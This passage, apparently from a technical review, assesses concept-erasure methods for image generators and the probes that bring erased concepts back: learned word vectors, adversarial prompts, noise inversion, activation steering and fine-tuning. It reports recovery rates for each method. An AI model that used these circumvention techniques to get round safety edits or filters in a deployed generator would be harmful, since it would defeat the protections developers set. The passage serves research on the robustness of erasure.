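The edit has met its objective exactly. Someone who types "church" gets a barn and might conclude that the model can no longer draw steeples, but the prompt "chapel" still produces the old output.

The edit would leave "chapel" unchanged even if it weren't on the preservation list. If E contains only "church", P is empty and the penalty λ is 0.1, "chapel" still gives (1, 0), because its vector is orthogonal to the vector for "church". The penalty also keeps a trace of the old output for "church", which now gives about (0.09, 0.91).

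Redirecting "chapel" as well produces a matrix with the rows (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and no prompt vector can then produce the output (1, 0). But the layers that turn (1, 0) into a steeple are unchanged, so a tester with access to internal activations could set the matrix's output to (1, 0) and get a steeple. An edit can therefore stop a matrix from producing a concept's output for any prompt and still only suppress the capability.

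In a real network, prompt vectors contain many more numbers than in the example, and those for related words overlap, so redirecting "church" also shifts "chapel" to some extent. This blocks more ways of producing the erased concept than the example suggests, but it also affects words the developer wanted to keep. A real model may also have no word for the leftover vector, in which case someone who can only type prompts may never find it.

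The text encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for "hill" in "a church on a hill" may carry information about the church. *MACE* (2024) addresses this by editing the cross-attention layers so that other words no longer carry traces of the erased phrase, then training a small add-on for each concept. The example also leaves out self-attention, another route by which an object can appear. It shows that a model can keep its knowledge of a concept when one route to it is blocked, but it can't show how many routes Stable Diffusion has or how much of the knowledge they give access to.

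### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Two other methods don't work through the concept's name. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the weights θ in the direction that raises the error:

θ ← θ + r · ∇L(θ)

L is the error in predicting the noise on pictures of the concept, and r is a small step size. Each update makes the model worse at denoising pictures of churches. Lu and colleagues say this directly reduces the likelihood of the concept, and they consider it closer to destruction than to avoidance.

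Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the squared error has no upper limit. It can also damage other concepts, since the weights that help the network draw steeples also help it draw other things. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2 percent of pictures after gradient ascent, compared with 75.0 percent after UCE. A large error also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A network that predicted the right noise with the wrong sign would have a large error but would still have all its knowledge. Real training is unlikely to produce an exact sign reversal, but it might produce a partial one.

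Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, take a detour. They first fine-tune the generator to produce more of the unwanted concept, then record how the weights changed and subtract a multiple of that change from the original model:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_old
θ_new = θ_old − α · τ

The task vector τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. If fine-tuning on churches raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then τ is 0.03 for that weight. The edit subtracts ατ from the original weight, so α = 2 lowers it to 0.50 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.44. Because the fine-tuning doesn't use the prompt, the edit doesn't depend on any particular wording.

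To test whether this makes a difference, Pham and colleagues trained a toy diffusion model on handwritten digits, using vectors of eight numbers as prompts, and erased the digit 0 from two copies. They trained one copy to draw one of the other nine digits when given the vector for 0, and edited the other with a task vector. The model was small enough that they could search every prompt on a grid. With three values in each of the eight dimensions, for example, the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. In the first copy, the search found other prompts that produced zeros with high probability. With the task-vector edit, the prompt most likely to produce a zero had a lower probability of doing so at every grid resolution.

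The grid's resolution is a budget of effort in the sense of the previous section. Pham and colleagues define the safety of an edited model as the coarsest grid on which some prompt brings the concept back with more than a chosen probability. They can't compute this for a full-size generator because the grid would be far too large.

The right value of α is hard to know in advance. Too small a value fails to remove the concept, and too large a value damages the rest of the model. Pham and colleagues estimate it with Diverse Inversion, which collects many different prompt vectors that produce the concept and checks the edit against all of them. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, task vectors left unrelated concepts recognisable in 60.4 percent of pictures.

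Task vectors should come closer to removal than ESD-x or UCE do, but they may not. The original model can already draw churches, so fine-tuning it on churches may mostly teach it to draw them all the time, rather than what they look like. Subtracting that change could produce a model that very rarely draws churches but still has much of the knowledge needed to draw them.

### Methods hardened against recovery

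Another group of methods searches for inputs that bring an erased concept back and erases those too. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) places RECE and STEREO in this group.

RECE, by Gong and colleagues, starts with a UCE edit. It then looks for a vector c′ that has the same effect in the edited model as the concept's name c had in the original, by minimising

Σ ‖W_new·c′ − W_old·c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

over all the key and value matrices. In the church example, this search lands on the direction of e₃, "chapel". RECE applies the UCE formula to the new vector, and the cycle can repeat. Gong and colleagues ran three rounds for unsafe content and one for artistic styles, which took about three seconds.

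The term λ‖c′‖² limits side effects. Without it, erasing c′ made pictures of unrelated things noticeably worse. The example suggests why, since the vector that brings back the steeple may also be needed for another word. The penalty shortens c′, and a shorter vector changes the matrix less.

RECE blocks more ways to reach a concept than UCE does, but it edits the same matrices and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Given this design, it should make the concept harder to elicit by prompting without greatly reducing the model's ability to draw it.

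STEREO has two stages. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as alternating between searching for tokens that bring the concept back and applying further erasure updates. Lu and colleagues add that it uses compositional fine-tuning, which adds and subtracts the noise predictions for several prompts. Since STEREO changes the weights by training and not just by redirecting keys and values, it could reach deeper into the network than RECE. But it did more damage to unrelated concepts, which were recognisable in 52.8 percent of pictures after STEREO and 71.7 percent after RECE. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also found that STEREO significantly degraded concepts it should have preserved.

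Recovery tests are harder to interpret when an erasure method has been hardened against attacks. *BARRIER* (2026), which presents an erasure method that doesn't use adversarial training, notes that STEREO holds up better against several attacks, as one would expect from a method "optimized directly against these attacks". If a model was trained to resist prompt searches, its resistance to another prompt search is weak evidence that the concept was removed. A different kind of test, such as having the model complete half of a picture, is more informative.

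### Erasing without the prompt

Xiang and colleagues argue that most erasure methods, including the hardened ones, redirect the link from text to image and leave the visual ability in place. Their method trains on pairs of pictures. For Van Gogh's style, they took 100 images and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, keeping the same content and layout.

The training adds noise to the Van Gogh picture but asks for a prediction that leads to the realistic one. A noise prediction always implies a clean picture, namely whatever remains after subtracting the noise. Working backwards from the realistic picture x_ref gives the target:

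ε_target = (xₜ − √a · x_ref) / √(1 − a)

Suppose √a = 0.8 and √(1 − a) = 0.6. If a pixel has the value 1.0 in the Van Gogh picture and the noise there is 0.5, the mixture is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. An ordinary diffusion model should predict the noise, 0.5. If the same pixel has the value 0.5 in the realistic picture, the new target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6, or about 1.17. With this target, the network learns to treat whatever makes the picture a Van Gogh as part of the noise.

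Xiang and colleagues apply this target to predictions made both with and without the prompt, which closes the gap in ESD's training. Another loss term trains the model to keep its original predictions on the realistic pictures. The model should then be unlikely to produce Van Goghs by any route, at least for inputs like those in training. But it may retain traces of the style, because a network probably has to detect Van Gogh's brushwork to strip it out.

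### Editing internal features

Sparse autoencoders, which Jang and colleagues used to look for traces of birds, can also be used to edit a generator more selectively. SAeUron, for example, attaches a sparse autoencoder to the generator and turns down the features that belong to the unwanted concept. The generator's own weights don't change, so removing the autoencoder restores the original behaviour, as Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*.

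Kumar and colleagues wanted an edit that nobody could simply detach, and one that would work on recent generators. Many erasure methods edit cross-attention, but *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) notes that newer diffusion transformers use a different attention mechanism. What the recent models still have in common, according to Kumar and colleagues, is a narrow layer between the text encoder and the part that makes the image. Their method, BLOCK, replaces that layer with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer while passing the signal through a large set of features, only a few of them active at once:

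features = TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc)
output = W_dec · features + b_dec

TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. The transcoder learns from 17,600 prompts and the original layer's outputs for them. To erase churches, BLOCK finds the features that activate on the word "church" and rewrites their columns of W_dec so that together they reproduce the output for an empty prompt. UCE can also redirect a concept to the empty prompt, but BLOCK edits individual features, which should do less harm to other concepts as long as they share few features with the erased one.

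The researchers tested BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Black Forest Labs' Flux, and two sizes of Infinity, which produces image tokens in sequence, much as a language model produces text. A vision-language model judged whether the pictures still showed the erased concept. When the concept was an object, 93.2 percent of Flux's pictures no longer showed it after BLOCK, compared with 87.5 percent after UCE. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed the object more often (84.5 percent of pictures, compared with 68.0 percent for BLOCK), but BLOCK did less harm to the other objects.

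The style results for Flux are less convincing than the object results because the judge recognised the requested style in only 31.8 percent of pictures from the unedited model, compared with 95.3 percent for objects. A model with no edit would therefore score about 68 percent on style erasure. UCE scored 67.4 percent, so by this measure it did no better than no edit. BLOCK scored 88.6 percent, an improvement of about 20 percentage points over the unedited model.

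Kumar and colleagues call the edit persistent even for someone with full access to the weights, meaning that there is no separate module to remove. That claim is about how hard the edit is to undo, and it is compatible with suppression. BLOCK changes one layer at the input and leaves the billions of weights that make the image unchanged. Its design suggests that it blocks the route from text to picture unusually precisely but leaves the ability to draw churches intact.

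### What developers do before release

Academic erasure methods target a named concept in a finished generator. Developers who release open-weight generators, whose weights anyone can download, have to deal with whole categories of content, and they can act before the generator is finished. The first version of Stable Diffusion instead came with a filter that checked generated pictures and blacked out the ones it flagged as unsafe. Because the code and weights were public, users could easily switch the filter off.

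For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained a new model. Filtering the data is meant to keep a model from learning the content at all, whereas erasure tries to make a trained model behave as if it hadn't. But filters miss things, and Gandikota and colleagues found that version 2.0 still produced explicit images, about half as many as version 1.4 on the same prompts. Users also reported that the filtering may have made the pictures worse.

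The academic methods have practical advantages for research on suppression and removal. Researchers have the unedited model for comparison, and each edit takes minutes or hours, so they can repeat it for churches, garbage trucks and Van Gogh while keeping everything else the same. Filtering requires a new training run, and Gandikota and colleagues note that the expense makes it hard to connect a particular change in the data with a change in what the model can do. If a developer fine-tunes a generator for safety and publishes only the result, outsiders can probe the released model, but without the earlier version they can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of any data filtering.

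## What probes find in erased image generators

If ESD-x and UCE only redirect the word "church", as their design suggests, a tester who reaches the image-making layers some other way should still get churches. Probes try to do this without changing the weights. In place of the blocked word, a tester can supply a learned vector, a particular pattern of starting noise, part of a picture, extra randomness during sampling, or a change to the internal activations. Extra randomness contains almost no information about churches, but the other inputs can contain a lot, and when they do, a recovered church is weaker evidence that the model can still make them on its own.

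Lu and colleagues tried several kinds of probe on the same edited models, so the probes can be compared directly. They erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ten were objects, including a church, a garbage truck, a golf ball and a tench (a freshwater fish), and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The seven erasure methods were UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u, task vectors, STEREO and gradient ascent. Object and style classifiers then judged whether each picture showed the concept. They recognised it in about 78 percent of the unedited model's pictures, so an edited model that scores in the seventies has recovered almost completely.

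A model that has only learned to avoid churches should draw them again when given a different cue, whereas a model whose concept of a church has been destroyed should fail with any cue. Lu and colleagues describe the effect of destruction more cautiously in the published version of the paper than in the preprint, saying that it lowers the unconditional likelihood of the concept, "potentially removing it entirely".

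### A learned word

Textual inversion, like DreamBooth, began as a way to personalise a generator, but it doesn't change the weights. A tester collects a few pictures of the concept, adds a made-up word to the vocabulary, and searches for the vector v that makes the model best at denoising those pictures when the prompt contains the new word:

v* = argmin over v of E‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c(v))‖²

This is the usual training error of a diffusion model. Ordinary training minimises it by changing the weights θ, while textual inversion holds θ fixed and changes only v, which affects the error through the encoded prompt c(v). In the earlier example with "church", "barn" and "chapel", the search would find the direction of "chapel", which still produced a steeple after the edit. In a real model it can also find a vector between those of real words, which no typed prompt would produce.

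In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues used textual inversion to test seven early erasure methods, five that change the model's weights and two that intervene during generation. They concluded that such methods fail to remove concepts. For example, after ESD had erased trucks from Stable Diffusion, the model drew them again when the prompt contained a word learned through textual inversion.

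Lu and colleagues repeated the test on newer methods and found large differences. After UCE, the classifiers recognised the concept in 4.4 percent of pictures prompted with its ordinary name and 71.2 percent of those prompted with a learned vector. The rate with a learned vector was 65.9 percent for ESD-x, 58.2 percent for RECE, 31.8 percent for ESD-u, 6.3 percent for STEREO, 6.2 percent for task vectors and 0.6 percent for gradient ascent. This order is roughly what one would expect from the methods' designs, with the most recovery after UCE, ESD-x and RECE, the three that change only cross-attention.

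They also used UnlearnDiffAtk, a program that searches for adversarial prompts. Its search is narrower because a prompt consists of existing tokens, while a learned vector can take any value. A learned vector brought the concept back in 58.2 percent of RECE's pictures and 0.6 percent of gradient ascent's. Adversarial prompts brought it back in 7.2 and 6.5 percent, so a tester who used only prompts would have thought the two methods about equally thorough.

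### The noise behind a picture

Every diffusion picture starts from noise, and a tester can choose that noise too. Some samplers add no randomness after the start, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. Running such a sampler backwards from a photograph of a church, a process called latent inversion, produces noise from which the model should be able to redraw the photograph. People use latent inversion to edit real photographs, and *M-ErasureBench* (2025) points out that text-based erasure does not account for inverted noise.

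The backward run is only approximate. At each step, the tester knows the cleaner picture zₜ₋₁ and wants the noisier picture zₜ that leads to it. For a sampler of this kind, the two satisfy

zₜ = C₁ · zₜ₋₁ + C₂ · ε(zₜ)

where C₁ and C₂ are known numbers. The unknown zₜ appears on both sides, because the network's noise prediction depends on the picture it receives. The usual shortcut is to use the prediction for zₜ₋₁ instead.

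For a picture with a single pixel, zₜ₋₁ = 1, C₁ = 0.9, C₂ = 0.4, and a network that always predicts half of its input, the shortcut gives 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. Putting 1.1 back into the right-hand side gives 1.12, repeating this gives 1.124, and the values settle at 1.125, which satisfies the equation exactly. The shortcut's error of 0.025 is small, but such errors add up over 50 steps and can make the picture unrecoverable.

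Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, used an inversion method that refines each step. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. For each picture of an erased concept, they used its caption to guide a search for a noise pattern in the edited model, then had the same model redraw the picture from that noise. The copies were close, with a typical error of at most about 6 percent of the brightness range. Pictures with fine texture, such as brickwork and brushstrokes, came out somewhat worse than smooth ones.

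A strange enough noise pattern might force almost any picture out of a model, so Rusanovsky and colleagues also asked whether the patterns were ones the model might plausibly start from. They compared how likely the patterns are under the normal distribution that starting noise comes from:

relative distance = EMD(erased pictures, normal) / EMD(other pictures, normal)

EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much one set of likelihoods would have to shift to match another. The "other pictures" are ordinary photographs without the concept. A ratio near 1 means that the noise needed to produce churches is about as likely as the noise needed to produce other pictures. A successful erasure should give a much higher ratio, and the paper illustrates this with an invented distribution whose ratio is 43. The highest ratio for any real method was 2.49, for ESD applied to parachutes, and many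 edited models scored about the same as the model before editing.

But the likelihood of a noise pattern under this distribution depends only on the sum of the squares of its numbers. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 of them. Rearranging them so that the large ones traced the outline of a church would not change the likelihood. The low ratios therefore show only that the patterns have an ordinary overall strength, and the patterns could still contain information about the picture.

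The researchers also found many different noise patterns that produce a given picture, by starting the search from unrelated images. They used ten such images for a Van Gogh and for a tench, and the copies differed only in details such as shirt buttons, fins and blur. They infer that fully erasing a concept may be intractable because so many noise patterns can still produce it. Since the search succeeds so easily, it might also work for pictures of things the model never learned.

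In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the text prompt from the inversion procedure. They inverted pictures that the original model had generated before any erasure. When they tried to invert a Van Gogh-style picture with his name in the prompt, the edited model counteracted the name and the inversion failed. With an empty prompt and the usual shortcut, the result was closer to the target but still lost the style. Their probe, also called TINA, keeps the prompt empty and corrects each backward step until it nearly satisfies the equation above.

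A classifier recognised a tench in 68 to 78 percent of TINA's pictures in all five edited models. One of these was STEREO, where TINA reached 72 percent and three text-based searches reached at most 2 percent. For Van Gogh's style, TINA reached 70 to 80 percent in seven edited models and 44 percent in STEREO. Searching for an adversarial prompt worked better than TINA in two models whose erasure methods weren't hardened against attacks. In one of them, the search reached 88 percent and TINA reached 80.

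Xiang and colleagues call a successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists". This is hard to accept because the rates for the tench are nearly the same across all five methods. The methods change the weights in different ways and do different amounts of damage, so one might expect the rates to vary more if TINA measured how much knowledge each method left behind. Either all five left the knowledge of fish almost equally intact, or the noise supplies so much of the picture that the differences between the models barely affect the result.

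They also offer evidence from inside the network. They collected 50 noise patterns for each of four erased concepts (tench, church, parachute and garbage truck) and plotted them in two dimensions. The patterns for different concepts overlapped, but the activations they caused in the middle of the network formed separate clusters. This shows that the network responds differently to patterns that look alike. But a network redrawing a church would be in a different state from one redrawing a fish, whether the images came from its weights or from the noise. The patterns for each concept also came from a different edited model, which could contribute to the separation.

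Latent inversion also works well in a separate benchmark. *M-ErasureBench* reports that when testers had the edited model's weights and used an empty prompt or just the word "image", the concept came back in more than half of the pictures for nearly every object class and method. Without the weights, the rate with an empty prompt was still above half for most classes.

### Part of a picture

A tester can also give the model an unfinished picture. For the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues covered the middle of a picture of the erased concept and had the edited model fill in the covered area. For the completion probe, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest. Both probes used the ordinary prompt.

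The classification results for inpainting are weaker evidence than they appear. The classifiers recognised the concept in 61.7 to 69.1 percent of pictures, depending on the method, compared with 77.7 percent for the unedited model. But they classified the whole picture, including the parts the tester had left uncovered, so they may have recognised a church even if its middle was blurred. Filling the covered area with grey would have shown how much of the score came from the surroundings.

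A CLIP score for the filled region alone, which measures how well that region matches the concept's name, is more useful. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. The differences are modest, and the ranking differs from the one learned vectors gave, since ESD-u now looks more thorough than gradient ascent. The model edited with task vectors had resisted learned vectors, but it filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

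The completion test separates the methods better. When the original model did the first five steps, the model edited with UCE finished the picture with the concept in it 42.7 percent of the time, rising to 62.1 percent when the original model did ten. For RECE the figures were 36.5 and 45.4 percent. After five steps the picture is still mostly noise, with perhaps a tall pale shape where the tower will be, so the edited model has to add the windows, brickwork and other details. As with learned vectors, RECE's results look much like UCE's when the test doesn't rely on typed prompts.

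STEREO scored 3.2 percent when it took over a picture after five steps by the original model, and 21.2 percent after ten. Its developers had hardened it against searches for words that bring the concept back, but a half-finished picture is a different kind of input. Some of what produces the concept must have survived the training, unless ten steps by the original model already settle most of the picture. That seems unlikely, because the other thorough methods, gradient ascent and task vectors, scored only 3.2 and 6.1 percent from the same starting pictures.

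A low completion score doesn't prove removal either. Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the wrong noise on pictures of churches, so the model might turn a half-finished church into something else because it still responds to churches.

### More randomness

The noise-based probe supplies no picture and no learned vector. After each denoising step, Lu and colleagues added more random noise than the sampler normally would:

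xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − α · ε_D) + η · ε

The bracket is the usual step, which subtracts a scaled part of the predicted noise ε_D. The last term adds fresh noise ε, scaled by η, which they varied between 1.0 and 1.85. If an edited model guides the picture away from churches only weakly, a random push may be enough to return it to a path that leads to one. They ran the probe several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept according to CLIP.

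Their comparison of samplers suggests that the results of the usual erasure tests depend on the sampler. ESD-u models drew the erased concept in 1 percent of pictures with a sampler that adds no randomness after the start, 13.0 percent with a standard sampler that adds some at every step, and 27.7 percent with the probe's extra noise. For UCE the figures were 4.4, 16.9 and 21.9 percent. Much of the recovery therefore came from settings that an ordinary user might choose without trying to defeat the erasure. Under the probe, task vectors reached 11.0 percent, gradient ascent 2.7 percent and STEREO 1.1 percent.

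These recoveries are better evidence of suppression than a picture that a tester rebuilt from carefully chosen noise, because the input contains so little about the concept. In some cases, the probe also produced an image of a church where a learned vector and an adversarial prompt had failed.

Choosing the best of several pictures helps the probe. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) allowed a noise-based search only one attempt per test. The search brought the concept back in 4 percent of cases on average, and in 9 percent when the concept was an object. The two studies share only some of their erasure methods and concepts, so they aren't directly comparable, but the number of attempts should count as part of a probe's budget.

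Lu and colleagues support the probe with a proof sketch that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that the edited model retains some signal of the concept, which is what the probe is meant to test. The result is also very weak, since normally distributed noise gives every possible picture some tiny probability.

### Steering with a classifier

The published version of the study adds a probe that steers the picture as it forms. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate, at any noise level, whether a half-formed picture is on its way to showing the concept. At each step they then shifted the picture in the direction that raises the estimate:

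xₜ ← xₜ − s · σₜ · ∇L

L is the classifier's error measured against the answer "yes, a church", s is the steering strength, and σₜ makes the shift larger while the picture is still noisy. The classifier learned from pictures of churches, so this probe supplies far more information than random noise does.

The figures for this probe are second-hand, from the website Paper Notes' summary of the final paper by Lu and colleagues, though the summary's other numbers match the preprint. Steering brought the concept back in 47.8 percent of pictures for ESD-x, 45.6 for UCE, 33.3 for RECE, 30.2 for task vectors, 5.8 for STEREO and 3.7 for gradient ascent. Adding extra noise raised the rate to 75.6 percent for UCE and 73.3 percent for ESD-x, nearly as often as the unedited model draws these concepts. STEREO rose to 20.3 percent, close to its figure for half-finished pictures, and gradient ascent barely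 changed, at 4.1 percent.

With task vectors, the rate was 6.2 percent using a learned vector and 30.2 percent under steering. If these figures are right, task vectors look less like removal under steering than they did with the learned vector. The higher rate fits the suspicion that subtracting a task vector makes churches rare but leaves much of the knowledge needed to draw them.

### Destruction or damage

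The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifiers recognised the erased concept, as reported in Lu and colleagues' preprint. The last column gives the percentage for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned vector | Adversarial prompt | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
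| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Every method scores below 5 percent on the ordinary prompt, so those scores barely show how differently the methods perform under the probes. The methods that resist the probes best also do the most damage to everything else the generator draws. They may therefore seem to destroy one concept partly because they damage the whole generator, which would make it draw churches badly too.

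A rough calculation suggests that most of the loss after STEREO and gradient ascent is specific to the erased concept or things near it, rather than general damage. The classifiers recognised unrelated concepts about 0.7 times as often after STEREO as after UCE. If STEREO differed from UCE only by harming all concepts equally, a learned vector should have brought the erased concept back in about 50 percent of pictures (0.7 × the 71.2 percent for UCE). It did so in 6.3 percent. The same reasoning predicts about 50 percent for gradient ascent, but the actual figure was 0.6 percent.

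The damage from erasing a concept may fall mostly on neighbouring concepts, and an average over unrelated ones would miss it. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) lists harm to neighbouring concepts among the side effects that existing measures miss. If an edit aimed at churches ruins all tall stone buildings, a failed search for a church may only mean that the model can no longer draw towers. One way to check is to run the same search for a neighbour that nobody meant to erase, such as a lighthouse. If a learned vector can't produce lighthouses either, the failure with churches is weak evidence about churches in particular.

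It also isn't clear how much erasing one concept should affect related ones. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should affect Edvard Munch's, which is related, and vice versa. They say current methods can't control this in any case.

They also tested for destruction by watching what replaces the concept as the edit gets stronger. If the edit destroys the concept but leaves the guidance intact, the word "church" should still steer the picture towards churches, and the model should draw the nearest thing it can, which should be much the same every time. If the edit changes the guidance, the word should lead to a mixture of unrelated pictures.

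The researchers generated 25 pictures per concept at each of several edit strengths and measured how far the pictures had moved from the originals in CLIP's representation. Gradient ascent and task vectors moved the pictures steadily and tended to settle on one replacement. ESD-x and ESD-u switched more abruptly, produced more varied pictures and then changed little as the edit grew stronger. These results support the distinction between removing a concept and avoiding it, but the researchers note that avoidance can also give a consistent replacement. UCE does this when the edit redirects "church" to "barn".

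On the available evidence, UCE, RECE, ESD-x and probably ESD-u suppress concepts rather than remove them, because several different probes bring the concepts back. The evidence about STEREO and task vectors is mixed. Gradient ascent comes closest to removal. It resisted five or six probes, though another might still succeed, and it badly damaged the generation of unrelated concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

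The remaining kind of probe works on the network's internal activations rather than the prompt or the picture. These activations are hard to use directly because a layer may have a thousand channels but represent many thousands of properties. Each channel therefore helps represent many properties, and no single channel means "cat".

A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them. It is a small network that rewrites the activation h as a longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

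z = TopK(ReLU(W_e · (h − b_d) + b_e))
ĥ = W_d · z + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest few values. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d to make the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to h. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something that occurs as a unit, such as fur or a wheel. Each feature's column of W_d is the direction in which it moves the activation, so adding the fur feature's column to h should put more fur into the picture.

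Shi and colleagues built a probe called SAE-Audit on this idea. They wrote pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, for example a cat in one and a dog in the other. They kept only the cases in which the original model drew a cat for the first prompt but not for the second, and the edited model drew no cat for the first. They then recorded both models' activations and trained sparse autoencoders only on the original model's activations, at the three blocks that responded most to the concept.

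The next step was to find features that respond to cats in the original model but much less in the edited one. For each feature, they took the average difference between the cat prompt and the dog prompt. A is that difference in the original model, divided by how much it varies between cases, and R is the share of it that remains in the edited model, limited to between 0 and 1. The score is

V = A · (1 − R)

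Suppose a feature's average difference is 2.0 in the original model, with a spread of 0.5, and 0.3 in the edited model. Then A = 4, R = 0.15 and V = 3.4. If the difference in the edited model were 1.8 instead, R would be 0.9 and V would be 0.4. The probe consists of the ten highest-scoring features at each block, 30 in all. During generation, the tester adds these features' directions to the edited model's activations at every step and every position in the picture, scaling each in proportion to the feature's average difference in the original model.

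The added directions are the same for every prompt and random starting point. Shi and colleagues chose the strength of these directions using one scene, then measured recovery on another scene that they hadn't used to choose either the strength or the features. As a control, they applied the same values to randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered when the detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often with the selected features than with the random ones, and the difference was significant in a paired statistical test.

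They tested 13 concepts with six erasure methods, which makes 78 pairs. In 11 pairs, too few cases passed the initial checks. They recovered the concept in 40 of the remaining 67, including 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters and logos. Some of the recovery rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
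|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Monet's style | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat's style | 94 | 55 | 78 |

Random features gave 0 to 4 percent for all of these. The only two failures among the 28 pairs for objects and nudity were the cat and the fire hydrant after ESD-u. They may have failed because ESD-u alters layers that help draw the object. But bicycles and trucks came back after ESD-u, so altering those layers wasn't enough to remove them.

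The count of 40 probably overestimates how often the probe would work on new cases. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had seen test results before they settled some details of the method, and they reused the same test scenes in later runs. They also ran everything under two rules for choosing the three blocks and counted a pair among the 40 if it passed under either. One rule gave 22 recoveries and the other 37. When they fixed the settings in advance and generated new pictures for one pair, cats erased with UCE, the detector found cats in only 7 of 48, below their threshold.

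The detector can register a recovery even when the picture has lost other parts of the scene. In 31 of the 40 pairs, the pictures also stayed close enough to the edited model's version of the scene to pass a further check. In some of the others, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and left out the person the prompt asked for.

The poor results for styles don't show that erasure removes styles more thoroughly than objects. The detector recognised Monet's style in only 47 percent of the original model's pictures and Van Gogh's in 68 percent, so there was less to recover. A simpler intervention, which adds the whole average difference between the two kinds of prompt without breaking it into features, brought back the brushwork of both painters. Averaged over all the styles, its rate was 37 percent, against 24 percent for the sparse features. Styles may be spread over too many features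 for a few dozen to capture them.

The probe injects directions taken from the original model, which could still draw cats, and these can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. So a recovered cat shows that the edited model's later layers can still turn the original model's signal for "cat" into a picture of one, just as setting the matrix's output to (1, 0) gave a steeple in the church example. It doesn't show that the edited model can still produce the signal itself. Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how much information remains after erasure. They found that directions for the wrong concept worked in only 4 percent of cases on average, so recovering a concept takes more than disturbing the network in some structured way.

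Jang and colleagues copied feature values into image classifiers and included a control network fine-tuned without birds, which also recognised birds again. SAE-Audit has no such control, because every generator in it began as a model that had learned the concept. Injecting the direction for "cat" into a generator trained without cats would show how much of the recovery depends on anything that survived the edit.

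## What further training brings back in image generators

Unlike probes, relearning tests change the edited model's weights, and what a recovery shows depends on what information the training supplies. Some testers train on pictures that don't contain the erased concept, such as portraits of other people when the concept is an actor. Others train on a few pictures of the concept itself. Testers can also reverse the erasure objective, which needs no new pictures but may need a copy of the original model to set the target.

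The clearest sign of suppression is that a model can draw an erased concept again after training on unrelated pictures, because it can't learn from those pictures what the concept looks like.

### Training on unrelated pictures

Developers may erase a concept from a generator and later fine-tune the generator for another purpose. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this fine-tuning can accidentally bring the concept back, which they call concept resurgence. Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, they tested SDD and EraseDiff, which also fine-tune the model away from a concept, and SalUn and SHS, which first find the weights most involved in the concept and then train those.

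In one task they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained each edited model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. They then prompted the models with the names of the erased celebrities and used a face-recognition network to check the results. In another task they erased cars, ships and birds together and trained on pictures of things like trout, roses and lobsters. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector recognised the erased concept.

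| Method | Celebrities, before training | Celebrities, after | Objects, before training | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
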